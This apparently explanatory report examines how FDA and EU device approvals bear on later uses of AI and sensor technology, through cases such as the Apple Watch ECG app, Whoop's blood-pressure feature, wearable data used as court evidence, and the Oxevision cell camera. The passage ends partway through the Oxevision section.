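# When AI technology approved for medical or safety purposes is put to other uses

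## What a medical or safety approval covers

A medical or safety approval is permission to sell or use a technology for a stated purpose. People often find other uses for the technology later, and the approval may have little bearing on those. Breathing machines for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which a sleeper's breathing repeatedly stops, are a mild example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, clears these machines to keep the airway open at night. Most of them also log when the patient wears the mask, and many send the log out through a built-in modem. Doctors use the log to adjust treatment. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses it to decide whether to keep paying for a machine after the first three months. Among other things, the patient must have worn the mask for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in a 30-day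 stretch. The insurer is therefore using a treatment device to check on patients, a purpose the FDA did not examine.

Technologies have moved in similar ways from hospitals and road-safety schemes into shops, workplaces and police stations. To judge any of these moves, one has to know what the original approval covered. In medicine, that depends mostly on what the maker says about the product.

### Intended use

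Under the U.S. Code, an instrument, machine or similar article is a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body, so the technology alone does not determine whether a product is a device. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives the example of software that transcribes a doctor's notes. The FDA would probably not regulate this software, but if it began to suggest diagnoses, the agency could regulate that function as a device.

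The FDA can look beyond a maker's stated purpose when it determines a product's intended use. *Meaning of intended uses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Officials can find evidence of that intent in labels, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. The intended use can also change after the first sale. A distributor who intends a device for different uses than its supplier did has to provide labelling for the new uses.

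A maker applying to the FDA states the product's intended use, which is its general function, and its indications for use, which are the particular conditions, patients and settings. Reviewers judge safety, accuracy and usability against that statement, so their findings may not hold for other people or settings. Under a newer arrangement for AI products, the FDA can approve a plan of software updates in advance, but according to Sandalow and colleagues, the updates must stay within the original intended use and indications.

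Congress has also excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016: administrative software for health care facilities, electronic patient records, software that stores or displays certain data, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease, and some clinical decision support software, which advises clinicians.

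### Routes onto the US market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and the class largely decides how much evidence a maker has to supply. The main routes, and the arrangements under which a product can go on sale with no review, are these:

| Route | When it applies | What the FDA tests |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate-risk device that resembles one already on sale | Whether the device has the same intended use as the older one and is as safe and effective |
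| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk device with no earlier equivalent | Whether regulatory controls can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness, and whether probable benefits outweigh probable risks |
| Premarket approval | High-risk device | Whether the maker's evidence, usually clinical, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Wellness exemption | Low-risk product for general health | Nothing before sale; the maker has to keep to certain claims |
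| Decision-support exclusion | Software that advises clinicians and meets the criteria Congress set | Nothing, because the software is not a device |
| Emergency use authorisation | Declared emergency with no adequate approved alternative | Whether the product may be effective, and whether known and potential benefits outweigh the risks |

Most of the argument among specialists concerns 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker compares its product with an older one, the "predicate". The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A cleared device can then serve as the predicate for a later one, which creates chains of devices. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, traces one chain from WRDensity, an AI program for interpreting breast density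 that the FDA cleared in 2020, back to 1991, when the agency's records of the chain end. Some of the older devices in it contain no AI.

Kim calls this rubber-stamping and describes 510(k) as a route with no testing requirements. That seems too strong. The Congressional Research Service lists performance testing among the things the FDA compares, and Sandalow and colleagues say only that the route often needs no clinical trial. Kim's point about the shortage of evidence from patients is better supported. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had listed up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered prospective trial. For three, researchers had measured outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

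The FDA has defended 510(k) review as a safeguard. In April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt certain radiology AI from the review, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The refusal may not be final, since the agency's log of device news, *CDRH New* (2026), lists a further notice dated 16 September about exempting the same kinds of software.

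When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device, and later makers can cite the first device as a predicate, as the agency explains in *De Novo Classification Request*. Their products can then go through a lighter review, but only if they have the same intended use. If a maker files a 510(k) for a new intended use, the FDA finds the product not equivalent, and the maker has to seek De Novo classification or premarket approval. A maker who wants to sell a product for a new medical purpose therefore normally faces a new review.

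How the FDA treats a wellness product depends largely on what its maker claims. According to the FDA's online questionnaire for developers, *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle?*, an app that encourages healthy habits and has nothing to do with disease is probably not a device. If the maker mentions a chronic disease, it may claim only that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and the link between the lifestyle and the disease must already be generally accepted. The product must also be low risk, which rules out implants, invasive products and technologies such as lasers that could hurt someone without specific controls. For products that meet these conditions, the FDA applies enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce its rules against products of that class.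 Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers design with this boundary in mind, avoiding explicit medical claims or presenting a product as a wellness tool, and that consumers may not realise the FDA never reviewed it.

Decision-support software escapes review for a different reason, which is that a professional stands between the software and the patient. To qualify, a program must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently check the basis for them. The FDA loosened its guidance on both wellness products and decision support in 2026.

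Emergency use authorisation requires a review, but to a lower standard. The evidence need only make it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective. The authorisation is temporary because it depends on a formal declaration by the US health secretary. The FDA still uses it, and the agency's August 2026 notices include one for an mpox test.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Pouyan Golshani and colleagues found the same 96% share up to the end of 2025, with 1,376 510(k) clearances among 1,430 devices, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The true total may be higher, because the FDA compiles the list from public information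 and does not consider it exhaustive.

Mesko also finds that 1,230 of the devices are for radiology. Software that reads scans has few obvious uses outside a clinic, so most authorised medical AI is probably unsuited to shops or police stations. Sensors, cameras and risk scores are more likely to be put to other uses, since they can work on almost anyone.

### Intended purpose in the EU and the UK

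European regulators also start from purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a device's "intended purpose" is the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in its clinical evaluation. Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implement older EU directives, define the term similarly but leave out the clinical evaluation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a private organisation designated by the government usually checks the manufacturer's evidence, whereas in the United States the FDA would do so.

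The European and British definitions refer to the manufacturer's own documents. American officials can also consider a product's design and how it reaches buyers, which in principle makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid regulation through careful wording. The practical effect is less clear, since many US makers still manage to keep their products classed as wellness products rather than medical devices.

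BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold a system that records electrical activity in the human body, including the brain, and stated that it was not for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that the system should still meet the EU's medical device rules because they covered products for investigating a physiological process. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice sided with BioSemi, ruling that such equipment is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Two laboratories could therefore own nearly identical recorders, only one of which is regulated as a medical device.

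The EU places some limits on changing a device's purpose later. A manufacturer may not suggest uses beyond the purpose for which the device was assessed. A distributor who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market generally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, much as an American seller has to provide new labelling.

### Off-label use

Clinicians have far more freedom than device makers. The U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) allows a practitioner to prescribe or administer any legally marketed device for any condition, provided there is a legitimate relationship with the patient. Clinicians may therefore use an approved product for a medical purpose its approval does not cover, which is called off-label use. The same section leaves in place the ban on promoting unapproved uses.

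Makers often know that doctors are using their products in unapproved ways. Under the federal rule on intended uses, that knowledge alone does not give a device a new intended use. Firms may also send clinicians scientific information about unapproved uses. In guidance from January 2025, covered in RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*, the FDA said it would not treat such information on its own as evidence of a new intended use if the firm follows the agency's recommendations.

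Off-label use is an ordinary part of medicine. Kim notes that many such uses have become standard care, and that they are sometimes the only option for children, whom researchers often cannot enrol in trials. Kim is concerned about products whose limits nobody can determine by inspecting them. A doctor can work out from a catheter's diameter and flow rate where else in the body it is likely to be safe. A machine-learning model is more like a drug, because someone has to test it in the new use to find out whether it is safe.

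Kim's example is Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, a program that flags scans with possible signs of stroke so that a doctor reads them sooner. Kim suggests that doctors who found the alerts usually right might begin to treat them as a diagnosis, but gives no instance of this. There is more evidence for the worry about performance. Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng reviewed 86 deep-learning systems for radiology in 2022 and, as Kim reports, 70 of them did worse on data from outside their own development. About half of the systems lost 5% or less, and a few lost more than 20%. Those systems were still doing the task they were built for, on other hospitals' data, and changing the task as well would presumably make the loss harder to predict.

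### When the new use is not medical

Suppose a company sells hospitals a pulse sensor that the FDA has cleared for monitoring patients, then offers it to a film studio that wants to know which scenes excite a test audience. Because the studio is not diagnosing or treating anyone, the sensor is not a medical device in that use, and the FDA has no authority to judge whether a fast pulse is a good sign of excitement.

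Using an approved medical product for a non-medical purpose differs from off-label use. A doctor who uses a product off-label still owes duties to the patient, and the product is still a device, so its maker must still report serious malfunctions and injuries. Once the purpose stops being medical, those protections mostly no longer apply. No regulator has checked whether the product does what the new buyer wants, and usually none will.

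Medical device rules also cover some products that are not used to diagnose or treat disease. The American definition includes products that affect the structure or function of the body, whether or not there is a disease to treat. The EU regulation lists some products with no medical purpose that must also meet device rules, including dermal fillers, laser hair-removal machines and certain brain stimulators. All of these products act on the body. A camera that watches someone or a program that scores them generally does not, so these provisions generally don't cover the technologies most likely to be used in an office or a police station.

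Other laws still apply. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceptive claims, and the film studio must follow employment, discrimination and privacy law. Most of these laws are enforced after the fact, through complaints and lawsuits, and do not require anyone to test the product first.

An unreviewed use can still be acceptable. Most products in shops have had no premarket review, and a device regulator would be poorly placed to decide how film studios should use pulse sensors. The lack of review matters more when the output affects someone who did not choose the product and cannot easily refuse it, such as an employee or a person in custody, whereas a patient who distrusts a device can usually ask for a second opinion.

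### Safety approvals and function creep

Outside medicine, "approval" can mean different things. In the EU, an authority certifies a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards without prior government approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks some of them afterwards and can order recalls. In both systems, the requirements mostly concern how the vehicle and its equipment perform on the road. Other laws mostly govern what a fleet owner later does with recordings from that equipment.

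Courts approve something different. A judge who issues a US search warrant decides that the police have good enough grounds to look in a particular place for particular things, but does not normally certify the accuracy of the equipment they will use. Courts sometimes also order or allow an agency to use a technology for a whole class of cases, with the purpose written into the court's order or the agency's promises to the court. There may be no regulator responsible for noticing when the agency goes beyond that purpose.

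Function creep occurs when a system or its data, justified for one purpose, comes to be used for others. Critics of public databases and surveillance use the term most. It is broader than off-label use because it also covers systems that never needed approval, and it does not imply that anyone broke the law. "Creep" suggests small, unannounced steps, though legislatures have sometimes expanded the use of a database by open vote.

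Whether a change counts as function creep can depend on how broadly the original purpose is described. If the apnoea machine's log was meant to help doctors adjust treatment, Medicare's use of it is a clear case, but if it was meant to show whether the patient was using the machine, Medicare is using it as intended. Agencies that describe their purposes broadly at the start leave themselves more room later and make function creep harder to prove.

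### Device, data and reputation

In the apnoea case, the machine stayed at the bedside and only its data was sent elsewhere. A device can also be moved, or a company can sell the same software to a new kind of customer. Sometimes neither the device nor its data moves, but people come to trust a product in one role because a regulator accepted it in another. These cases raise different problems and have different limits.

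When an approved device is itself put to a new use, the main problem is accuracy, because the original tests covered other people in other conditions. The FDA can limit such uses by restricting how a device is sold. A maker cannot simply sell a prescription-only device in shops, but this restriction does not apply to over-the-counter or wellness versions.

An accurate record of someone's sleep or medication may harm them if their employer obtains it. The limits on such uses come from privacy law, and device regulators have little role. The EU's data protection regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars further processing incompatible with those purposes. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors but generally not other recipients, so a record can lose its protection when it is passed on.

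An approval can affect other uses through reputation alone. An FDA rule treats it as misbranding to suggest that a 510(k) clearance amounts to official approval, but people still commonly say "FDA-approved". Mesko uses the phrase in the title of an article about 1,614 devices, 21 of which have premarket approval. Clearance can also matter where the FDA has no authority. Lunde argues that it often opens the way to sales around the world, including in poorer countries where nobody has tested the product on local patients. This influence is hard to demonstrate in any single case because buyers seldom record why they trusted a product, and often the only evidence is the seller's advertising.

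## Smartwatches and the exemption for wellness products

An Apple Watch is a consumer product that runs some medical software. Its optical sensor shows the wearer's pulse during a run, a function the FDA does not have to review. The agency did review software that searches the same pulse data for signs of a heart disorder. A company that adds a measurement to a watch, ring or wristband has to work out whether it needs FDA review, and the agency has changed its position on blood pressure.

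### The 2018 electrocardiogram decision

In August 2018 Apple asked the FDA to classify an app that turns the Apple Watch into a simple electrocardiograph, an instrument that records the heart's electrical activity. The user holds a finger on the watch's crown for 30 seconds, which completes a circuit between that hand and the opposite wrist. The app then labels the recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or inconclusive. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and people can have it without noticing. The FDA granted the request the following month through the De Novo route.

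The agency's summary of the decision, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes, sets out a narrow use for the app. Adults aged 22 or over can use it without a prescription, but the readings are for information only, and users should not act on them without consulting a health professional. The app cannot detect heart attacks, and Apple does not intend it for people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or recommend it for people with other known rhythm disorders.

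Apple's trial enrolled 602 people at five sites, roughly half of them in atrial fibrillation at the time. Each made a recording on a prototype watch while a standard 12-lead electrocardiograph recorded the same heartbeats, and three cardiologists classified the recordings independently. When the app gave a result, it correctly identified 236 of 240 people with atrial fibrillation (98.3%) and 238 of 239 with a normal rhythm (99.6%), exceeding the targets of 90% and 92%.

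The app could not read or classify the recordings of 68 of the 556 people with a result, about one in eight. When those people are counted, the chance that someone in atrial fibrillation would be told so falls to 85.2%.

The participants were also unlike most people who buy a smartwatch. Their median age was 71, and more than nine in ten of the atrial fibrillation group had a persistent or permanent form of it, so many would have fallen under the app's exclusion for people already diagnosed. Apple needed confirmed cases to measure the app against, but a sample in which half the people are ill makes a positive result look more reliable than it will be in general use. If 10,000 people used the app and 1% of them had atrial fibrillation, then at the trial's rates it would correctly flag about 98 people and wrongly flag about 40, so roughly seven in ten alerts would be right. If only one user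 in 1,000 had the condition, as might be true of younger people, about one alert in five would be right.

The FDA recognised that a false alarm could lead to unnecessary procedures and a missed case could delay treatment, but judged that labelling and tests of whether users understood the results would keep those risks acceptable. The decision also created a category for over-the-counter electrocardiograph software. According to records on Innolitics, Samsung obtained clearance for its own app by showing that it was no worse than Apple's, and the FDA cleared a revised version of Apple's app in the same category in October 2020 after a 546-person trial.

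At about the same time, Apple made a second De Novo request, for the feature that checks pulse data for irregular rhythms, which the FDA also granted. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, described Apple as "touting FDA approval" at the launch, but the FDA had classified two apps and had not approved the watch. The decisions clearly helped to sell the product, but they did not authorize any wider use of the data, and the next features to cause trouble were ones the FDA had never reviewed.

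### The two conditions

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2019, keeps the wellness exemption's two conditions, a general wellness purpose and low risk.

The first condition covers two kinds of claim. A maker may refer to general health, such as weight, fitness, sleep, stress or mental acuity, without mentioning any disease, or it may mention a chronic disease in the limited ways described earlier. Small differences in wording can therefore decide a product's status. An app marketed as promoting a healthy weight qualifies, but one marketed as treating obesity does not. The maker of an app that records sleep, work and exercise can say that this may help users live well with anxiety, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

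To assess risk, the FDA rules out invasive and hazardous products and recommends checking whether it already regulates products of the same type. A fitness company can sell a device that monitors blood oxygen during hikes, because the company makes no reference to disease and the sensor is harmless. If it offered the same device to patients with lung disease to monitor their condition, the product would be a medical device.

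The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the law treats wellness software and hardware differently. Congress's 2016 exclusion covers only software unrelated to disease. Hardware with the same purpose can still be a medical device, as can any product that makes one of the permitted references to disease, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for these products. Companies that sell them therefore depend on a policy that the agency can change without Congress.

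As well as being exempt from FDA review before sale, the maker of an exempt product does not have to register it with the agency, follow the quality rules for medical devices or report injuries and malfunctions. The FDA notes in the guidance that qualifying under the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

### The dispute over Whoop's blood pressure estimates

Whoop, a Boston company, sells a screenless wristband to people who want to track their sleep, training and recovery. In 2025 it offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which estimated the wearer's blood pressure each morning. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the user calibrates the band once against a blood pressure cuff. The software then bases its estimate on heart rate, the variation between heartbeats and patterns of blood flow during sleep. Whoop said it had trained the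 model on more than 32,000 nights of data from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

FDA staff met Whoop twice in May 2025 and told it that its blood pressure feature was a medical device. Whoop disagreed and kept selling it. On 14 July the FDA sent its *Warning Letter* (2025), arguing that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. On that view, a product that estimates blood pressure is diagnostic however it is marketed. The FDA pointed out that makers of ordinary blood pressure monitors often do not mention diagnosis either, and still need clearance.

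The FDA also used Whoop's advertising and design as evidence. Whoop had advertised "medical-grade" insights and displayed its blood pressure estimate on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange. The feature gave a daily range and midpoint instead of a live reading, but the FDA thought this made no difference. It also thought the disclaimers made no difference, because it had evidence that some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

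The FDA also argued that the feature would fail the low-risk condition even if its purpose were wellness. A band that wrongly showed normal blood pressure could reassure someone with hypertension, who usually has no symptoms to contradict it. The patient might then dismiss a doctor's high reading as nerves, and a delay in treatment could lead to a stroke or heart attack. The guidance's three questions about piercing, implants and lasers do not cover this risk from wrong information.

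Whoop replied that the feature was for wellness, like its tracking of breathing rate, and would not diagnose or treat anything. Its *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* added that the FDA's reading conflicted with the exclusion Congress had written into the 21st Century Cures Act. Whoop had a reasonable case that the boundary was inconsistent. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA already allowed blood oxygen readings as wellness features while requiring clearance for blood pressure and for glucose monitors sold for wellness. The dispute was also somewhat awkward politically. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who oversees the FDA, had told Congress less than a month earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, and had mentioned Whoop by name.

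A warning letter does not take a product off the market. The FDA has to go further, for example by asking a court for an injunction. In August, Whoop said it would not disable the feature, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Owlet, a maker of sock-like monitors for babies, withdrew its product in the United States after a 2021 warning letter over its pulse and oxygen alerts, and obtained De Novo authorisation for a successor in 2023.

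### What the FDA allowed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued the new guidance, without a public comment period. It may now treat products that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart-rate variability as wellness products if they use non-invasive sensing, such as light shone into the skin. The maker has to intend the readings solely for wellness, and the product must meet six conditions:

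- It does not enter the body.
- It uses no technology that could harm people without specific regulatory controls.
- Its purpose is not to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease.
- It is not a substitute for a device the FDA has authorised.
- It does not prompt or guide particular medical action.
- It shows values that look like clinical ones only if someone has validated them, for example through the maker's own testing or published research.

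Labels, advertisements and screens also may not mention specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or describe the readings as clinically accurate or medical grade. The product may tell a user that seeing a health professional could help, provided it does not name a condition or call the reading abnormal. This was another change. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* notes that the 2019 guidance did not mention notifications and that the FDA had treated alerts as evidence of a diagnostic purpose.

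One of the FDA's examples, a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to show activity and recovery, is very close to Whoop's product. The FDA would leave such a device alone if its blood pressure values were validated. Two industry observers told Fierce Healthcare they thought the guidance was related to the Whoop letter (*FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*). The FDA did not explain why a function it had called "not low-risk" six months earlier now counted as low-risk. It also kept its advice to check whether the agency already regulates products of the same type. The FDA had used that test against Whoop, and blood pressure monitors would seem to fail it.

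Some of the other conditions are hard to apply. Lawyers at Covington ask how a company can tell buyers that its figures are validated when it is not allowed to claim clinical accuracy. Lawyers at Cooley ask how a product can help people live well with a disease, which the guidance allows, if its labels cannot name the disease.

The FDA closed the Whoop case on 17 June 2026. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), the agency said it did not intend to enforce device rules against the feature "as modified", and that the decision did not cover other products or later changes. The letter does not describe the modifications, but Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, reports that they satisfied the agency's requirements for wellness devices. Whoop's members can therefore still see a blood pressure estimate that the FDA has never reviewed.

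In September 2025 the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that checks 30 days of pulse data and alerts the wearer to signs of hypertension. The feature needed clearance because it names the disease, even though it does not show a blood pressure figure. A company can now offer a blood pressure figure without clearance if it does not name the disease.

The change does not cover every kind of sensor. The FDA gave the example of a wearable that estimates glucose through tiny needles and is sold only to people without diabetes. Its claims would be acceptable, but it would not count as low risk because it pierces the skin. Optical glucose readings can qualify, even though the FDA warned the public in February 2024 against watches and rings that claimed to measure glucose without piercing the skin. At the time, it had not authorised any such product.

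### The argument over the change

Supporters say companies needed a clearer rule and that the review was too slow and expensive for such products. The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said firms should not be "left confused" about what the agency wanted. Rene Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, expected a "slew" of new products within two years. The fee for a 510(k) application was about $26,000 in the 2026 financial year, which is little for a company of Whoop's size. Most of the saving presumably comes from avoiding trials, paperwork and delay.

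Some doctors also support a lighter approach. In *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026), Jorge Nieva argues that the federal government does not need to regulate fitness trackers or relaxation apps. Thomas Kingsley thinks the FDA has mostly put existing practice into writing. That seems right for blood oxygen and pulse, but not for blood pressure, because the agency had just taken the opposite position on it.

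The best argument for access is that hypertension is common and has no obvious symptoms. Many people who would never buy a blood pressure cuff already wear a band, and a rough estimate could lead some of them to get a proper measurement. The benefit depends on how accurate the estimate is and how people respond to it.

Critics have focused on accuracy. A Duke University group that includes the biomedical engineer Jessilyn Dunn examined the policy in *Unaddressed Implications of the FDA's 2026 Guidance* (Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues, 2026). Martinez (2026) explains in *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* that the group's main complaint is that the FDA does not define "validated". The agency sets no minimum sample size or study design, does not ask for diverse participants or independent testers, and does not require the maker to publish the results.

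A good test of software that estimates blood pressure has to include people whose pressure changes after calibration. Software calibrated against a cuff starts with a rough value for the wearer's pressure. If it simply repeated that value each morning, it would look accurate in a study of people whose pressure hardly changed, but it would miss the rise that a wearer most needs to know about. Partly because of such problems, the European Society of Hypertension advised in 2022 against using cuffless devices to diagnose or manage hypertension.

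Dunn also worries that people often check an abnormal reading with a cleared device but may accept a normal one without checking, though she describes the evidence for this as anecdotal. If she is right, falsely normal readings would do more harm than false alarms and would be harder to notice, particularly since makers of wellness products have no duty to report malfunctions. Dunn also says that before the change, makers of devices with clinically relevant readings had to show the FDA that they were valid. This overstates how strict the old system was, because companies could already sell blood oxygen readings as a wellness feature.

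Two papers in the medical journal JAMA made a broader case in 2026. In one, *The Need to Avoid a Regulatory Gray Zone in Digital Wellness* (Whyte, 2026), John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, compares wellness technology with dietary supplements. Since 1994, US supplement makers have been able to make claims such as "supports memory" without meeting the standard of proof required of drugs. They have to print a disclaimer, but studies suggest that buyers may still assume someone has checked the claim.

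Whyte wants the FDA to continue to leave alone products that mainly encourage healthy behaviour, but to expect more evidence from those that give individual physiological readings or influence whether people seek care, Henry reports in *It’s time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*. Whyte also suggests independent performance tests, monitoring after sale for widely used products, and labels stating what kind of evidence supports them. The other JAMA paper, by Gregory Curfman, also raises the need for closer scrutiny, according to RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*.

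Whyte's proposal would regulate products by what they do, so companies would gain much less from wording their claims carefully. It would also bring back some of the regulatory burden that the FDA has just removed. Neither side has much direct evidence yet, because nobody has counted how many people the new readings have helped or misled.

The $399 Signal Ring is marketed as measuring blood pressure without a cuff or calibration, but it has no FDA clearance and its maker has not published its clinical results (Vargas, 2026, *This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise*). Oura, which makes a rival ring, has been lobbying Congress to create a "digital health screener" category that would be exempt from clearance, according to the column *‘Wellness’ feels like it’s losing all meaning in health tech*. The 2026 guidance does not specifically cover AI analysis of the readings or wellness chatbots.

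Other laws still apply when the FDA does not intervene. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* mentions product liability, state laws on biometric data, and rules on deceptive claims. According to Hethcoat's *The Wearables Tightrope*, customers in California filed a proposed class action in 2025 claiming that Whoop had misled them about its blood pressure feature, and they relied directly on the FDA's letter. Hethcoat, a lawyer, says it is unclear whether the FDA's later change of position will affect the case.

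### Wearable data in insurance, work and court

The readings can also reach people other than the wearer. Insurers and employers had started to use data from wearables well before the Apple decision, and they mostly wanted simple activity data.

In 2015 John Hancock, a US life insurer, began offering lower premiums and a free Fitbit wristband to customers who shared exercise data. In September 2018 it said it would attach this programme, called Vitality, to all its new life policies, though customers could decline to share their data. Vitality schemes in several countries also offered an Apple Watch at a low initial price, with monthly payments that fell when the customer exercised more. RAND Europe, a research institute, studied about 400,000 Vitality members in 2018 and found that those who took up the watch offer were active on about a third more days than before. Vitality had commissioned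 the study, and people who choose such an offer may already have been planning to exercise.

US law generally stops health insurers from charging sick people more, but lets employers' health plans offer rewards through wellness programmes. UnitedHealthcare's Motion programme paid members of participating plans up to about $4 a day for meeting walking targets. Hethcoat reports that some insurers now use wearables in similar reward schemes. These programmes count steps and workouts, which the FDA does not review, so they did not legally need the watch's medical status. The FDA's decision on Apple's electrocardiogram feature may have made the watch more attractive as a prize, but this is hard to establish.

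Employers have used the same approach with less willing participants. In 2013 the oil company BP gave Fitbits to thousands of its North American workers, who could earn points towards a cheaper health plan by walking a million steps. West Virginia went further and planned to penalise public employees who did not join an activity-tracking programme. They would be charged an extra $25 a month, and their deductible, the amount they pay before insurance starts, would rise by $500. Teachers objected strongly, and the state dropped the penalties in early 2018, around the time of a statewide teachers' strike.

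The legal limits on employers' wellness programmes come mostly from disability and genetic discrimination law. Employers may give medical examinations as part of a programme only if taking part is voluntary. In 2017 a federal judge found that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, had not justified allowing incentives worth up to 30% of the cost of an employee's insurance. The judge struck out the incentive rules from the start of 2019, and the commission has not settled on a replacement.

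FDA status could matter a little, because the commission considers whether an employer uses medical equipment when it decides whether a test counts as a medical examination. A worker could more easily argue that an app the FDA regulates as a heart monitor is medical equipment than that a step counter is. An employer may therefore find it easier to require a wellness product than a regulated one, even when both produce the same blood pressure estimate. No court appears to have decided the point.

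Criminal courts have accepted wearable data mainly as evidence of where people were and whether they were moving. In Connecticut, Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had shot his wife, Connie, at their home in December 2015. Her Fitbit recorded her moving for nearly an hour after the time he gave for the shooting. The trial judge admitted the data after hearing expert evidence on its reliability. A jury convicted Dabate of murder in 2022, the judge sentenced him to 65 years, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2025.

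George Burch, on trial in Wisconsin for murdering a woman in 2016, blamed her boyfriend, but the boyfriend's Fitbit had recorded only about a dozen steps during the hours in question. The jury convicted Burch. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2021 that prosecutors had not needed an expert to explain the device, because jurors could understand a step counter. That reasoning depended on the technology being familiar, so a more complicated reading, such as an estimate of blood pressure, might call for an expert. Neither court required the FDA to have reviewed the device.

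Heart data has had mixed results in court. After Myrna Nilsson's death in Adelaide, Australia, in 2016, prosecutors used activity and heart-rate records from her Apple Watch to argue that she had died earlier than her daughter-in-law's account implied. The jury acquitted the daughter-in-law in 2020. The watch recorded the data two years before the FDA reviewed any of Apple's heart software.

Police in Ohio obtained data from a pacemaker, which is clearly a medical device. Ross Compton said that when his house caught fire in 2016, he packed several bags and threw them out of a window. A cardiologist who examined his heart-rate and pacing records thought this highly improbable, given Compton's condition, and prosecutors charged him with arson and insurance fraud. The court dispute was about privacy and the police search, not the device's approval. The judge allowed the evidence in 2017, but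 Compton died in 2020 before a jury could consider it.

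## Oxevision, a camera used in police cells and psychiatric wards

Oxevision is a camera system that lets staff watch someone in a closed room and measure the person's pulse and breathing without going in. Roughly half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used it, and at least two police forces have put it in cells. Its maker, Oxehealth, an Oxford University spin-out that recently renamed itself LIO, was promoting the technology for police cells almost five years before the FDA reviewed it, so the FDA's decision cannot explain how it reached the police. Its use in hospitals is harder to explain, because regulators assessed the pulse and breathing readings as a medical device, but hospitals bought much more than those readings.

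### How the system works

A unit fixed high in the corner of the room holds a camera and infrared lights, which let it work in the dark. The software calculates the pulse from very slight changes in the brightness of bare skin that occur with each heartbeat, and it estimates the breathing rate from the movement of the chest. The person has to be still for either reading.

In July 2026 Elspeth Devanney, a director of nursing at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a trust in the north of England, told the Lampard Inquiry how a nurse takes a reading. The public inquiry, chaired by Baroness Kate Lampard, is examining the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. The nurse stands outside the patient's door with a tablet that shows the ward's bedrooms as squares, which are green if someone is inside. The nurse taps a square, asks for an observation and gets a clear live picture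 of the patient. If the patient is still, the nurse starts the measurement, and blobs appear on the picture. The reading is valid only if every blob is on the patient's body, so the nurse checks this before saving the two figures.

The current software reads pulses of 50 to 130 beats a minute and breathing rates of 8 to 39 a minute. Devanney confirmed that it sends no automatic alert when a patient's pulse or breathing changes. It traces both over time, but she said the trace was not medically accurate unless a nurse took the reading at the door.

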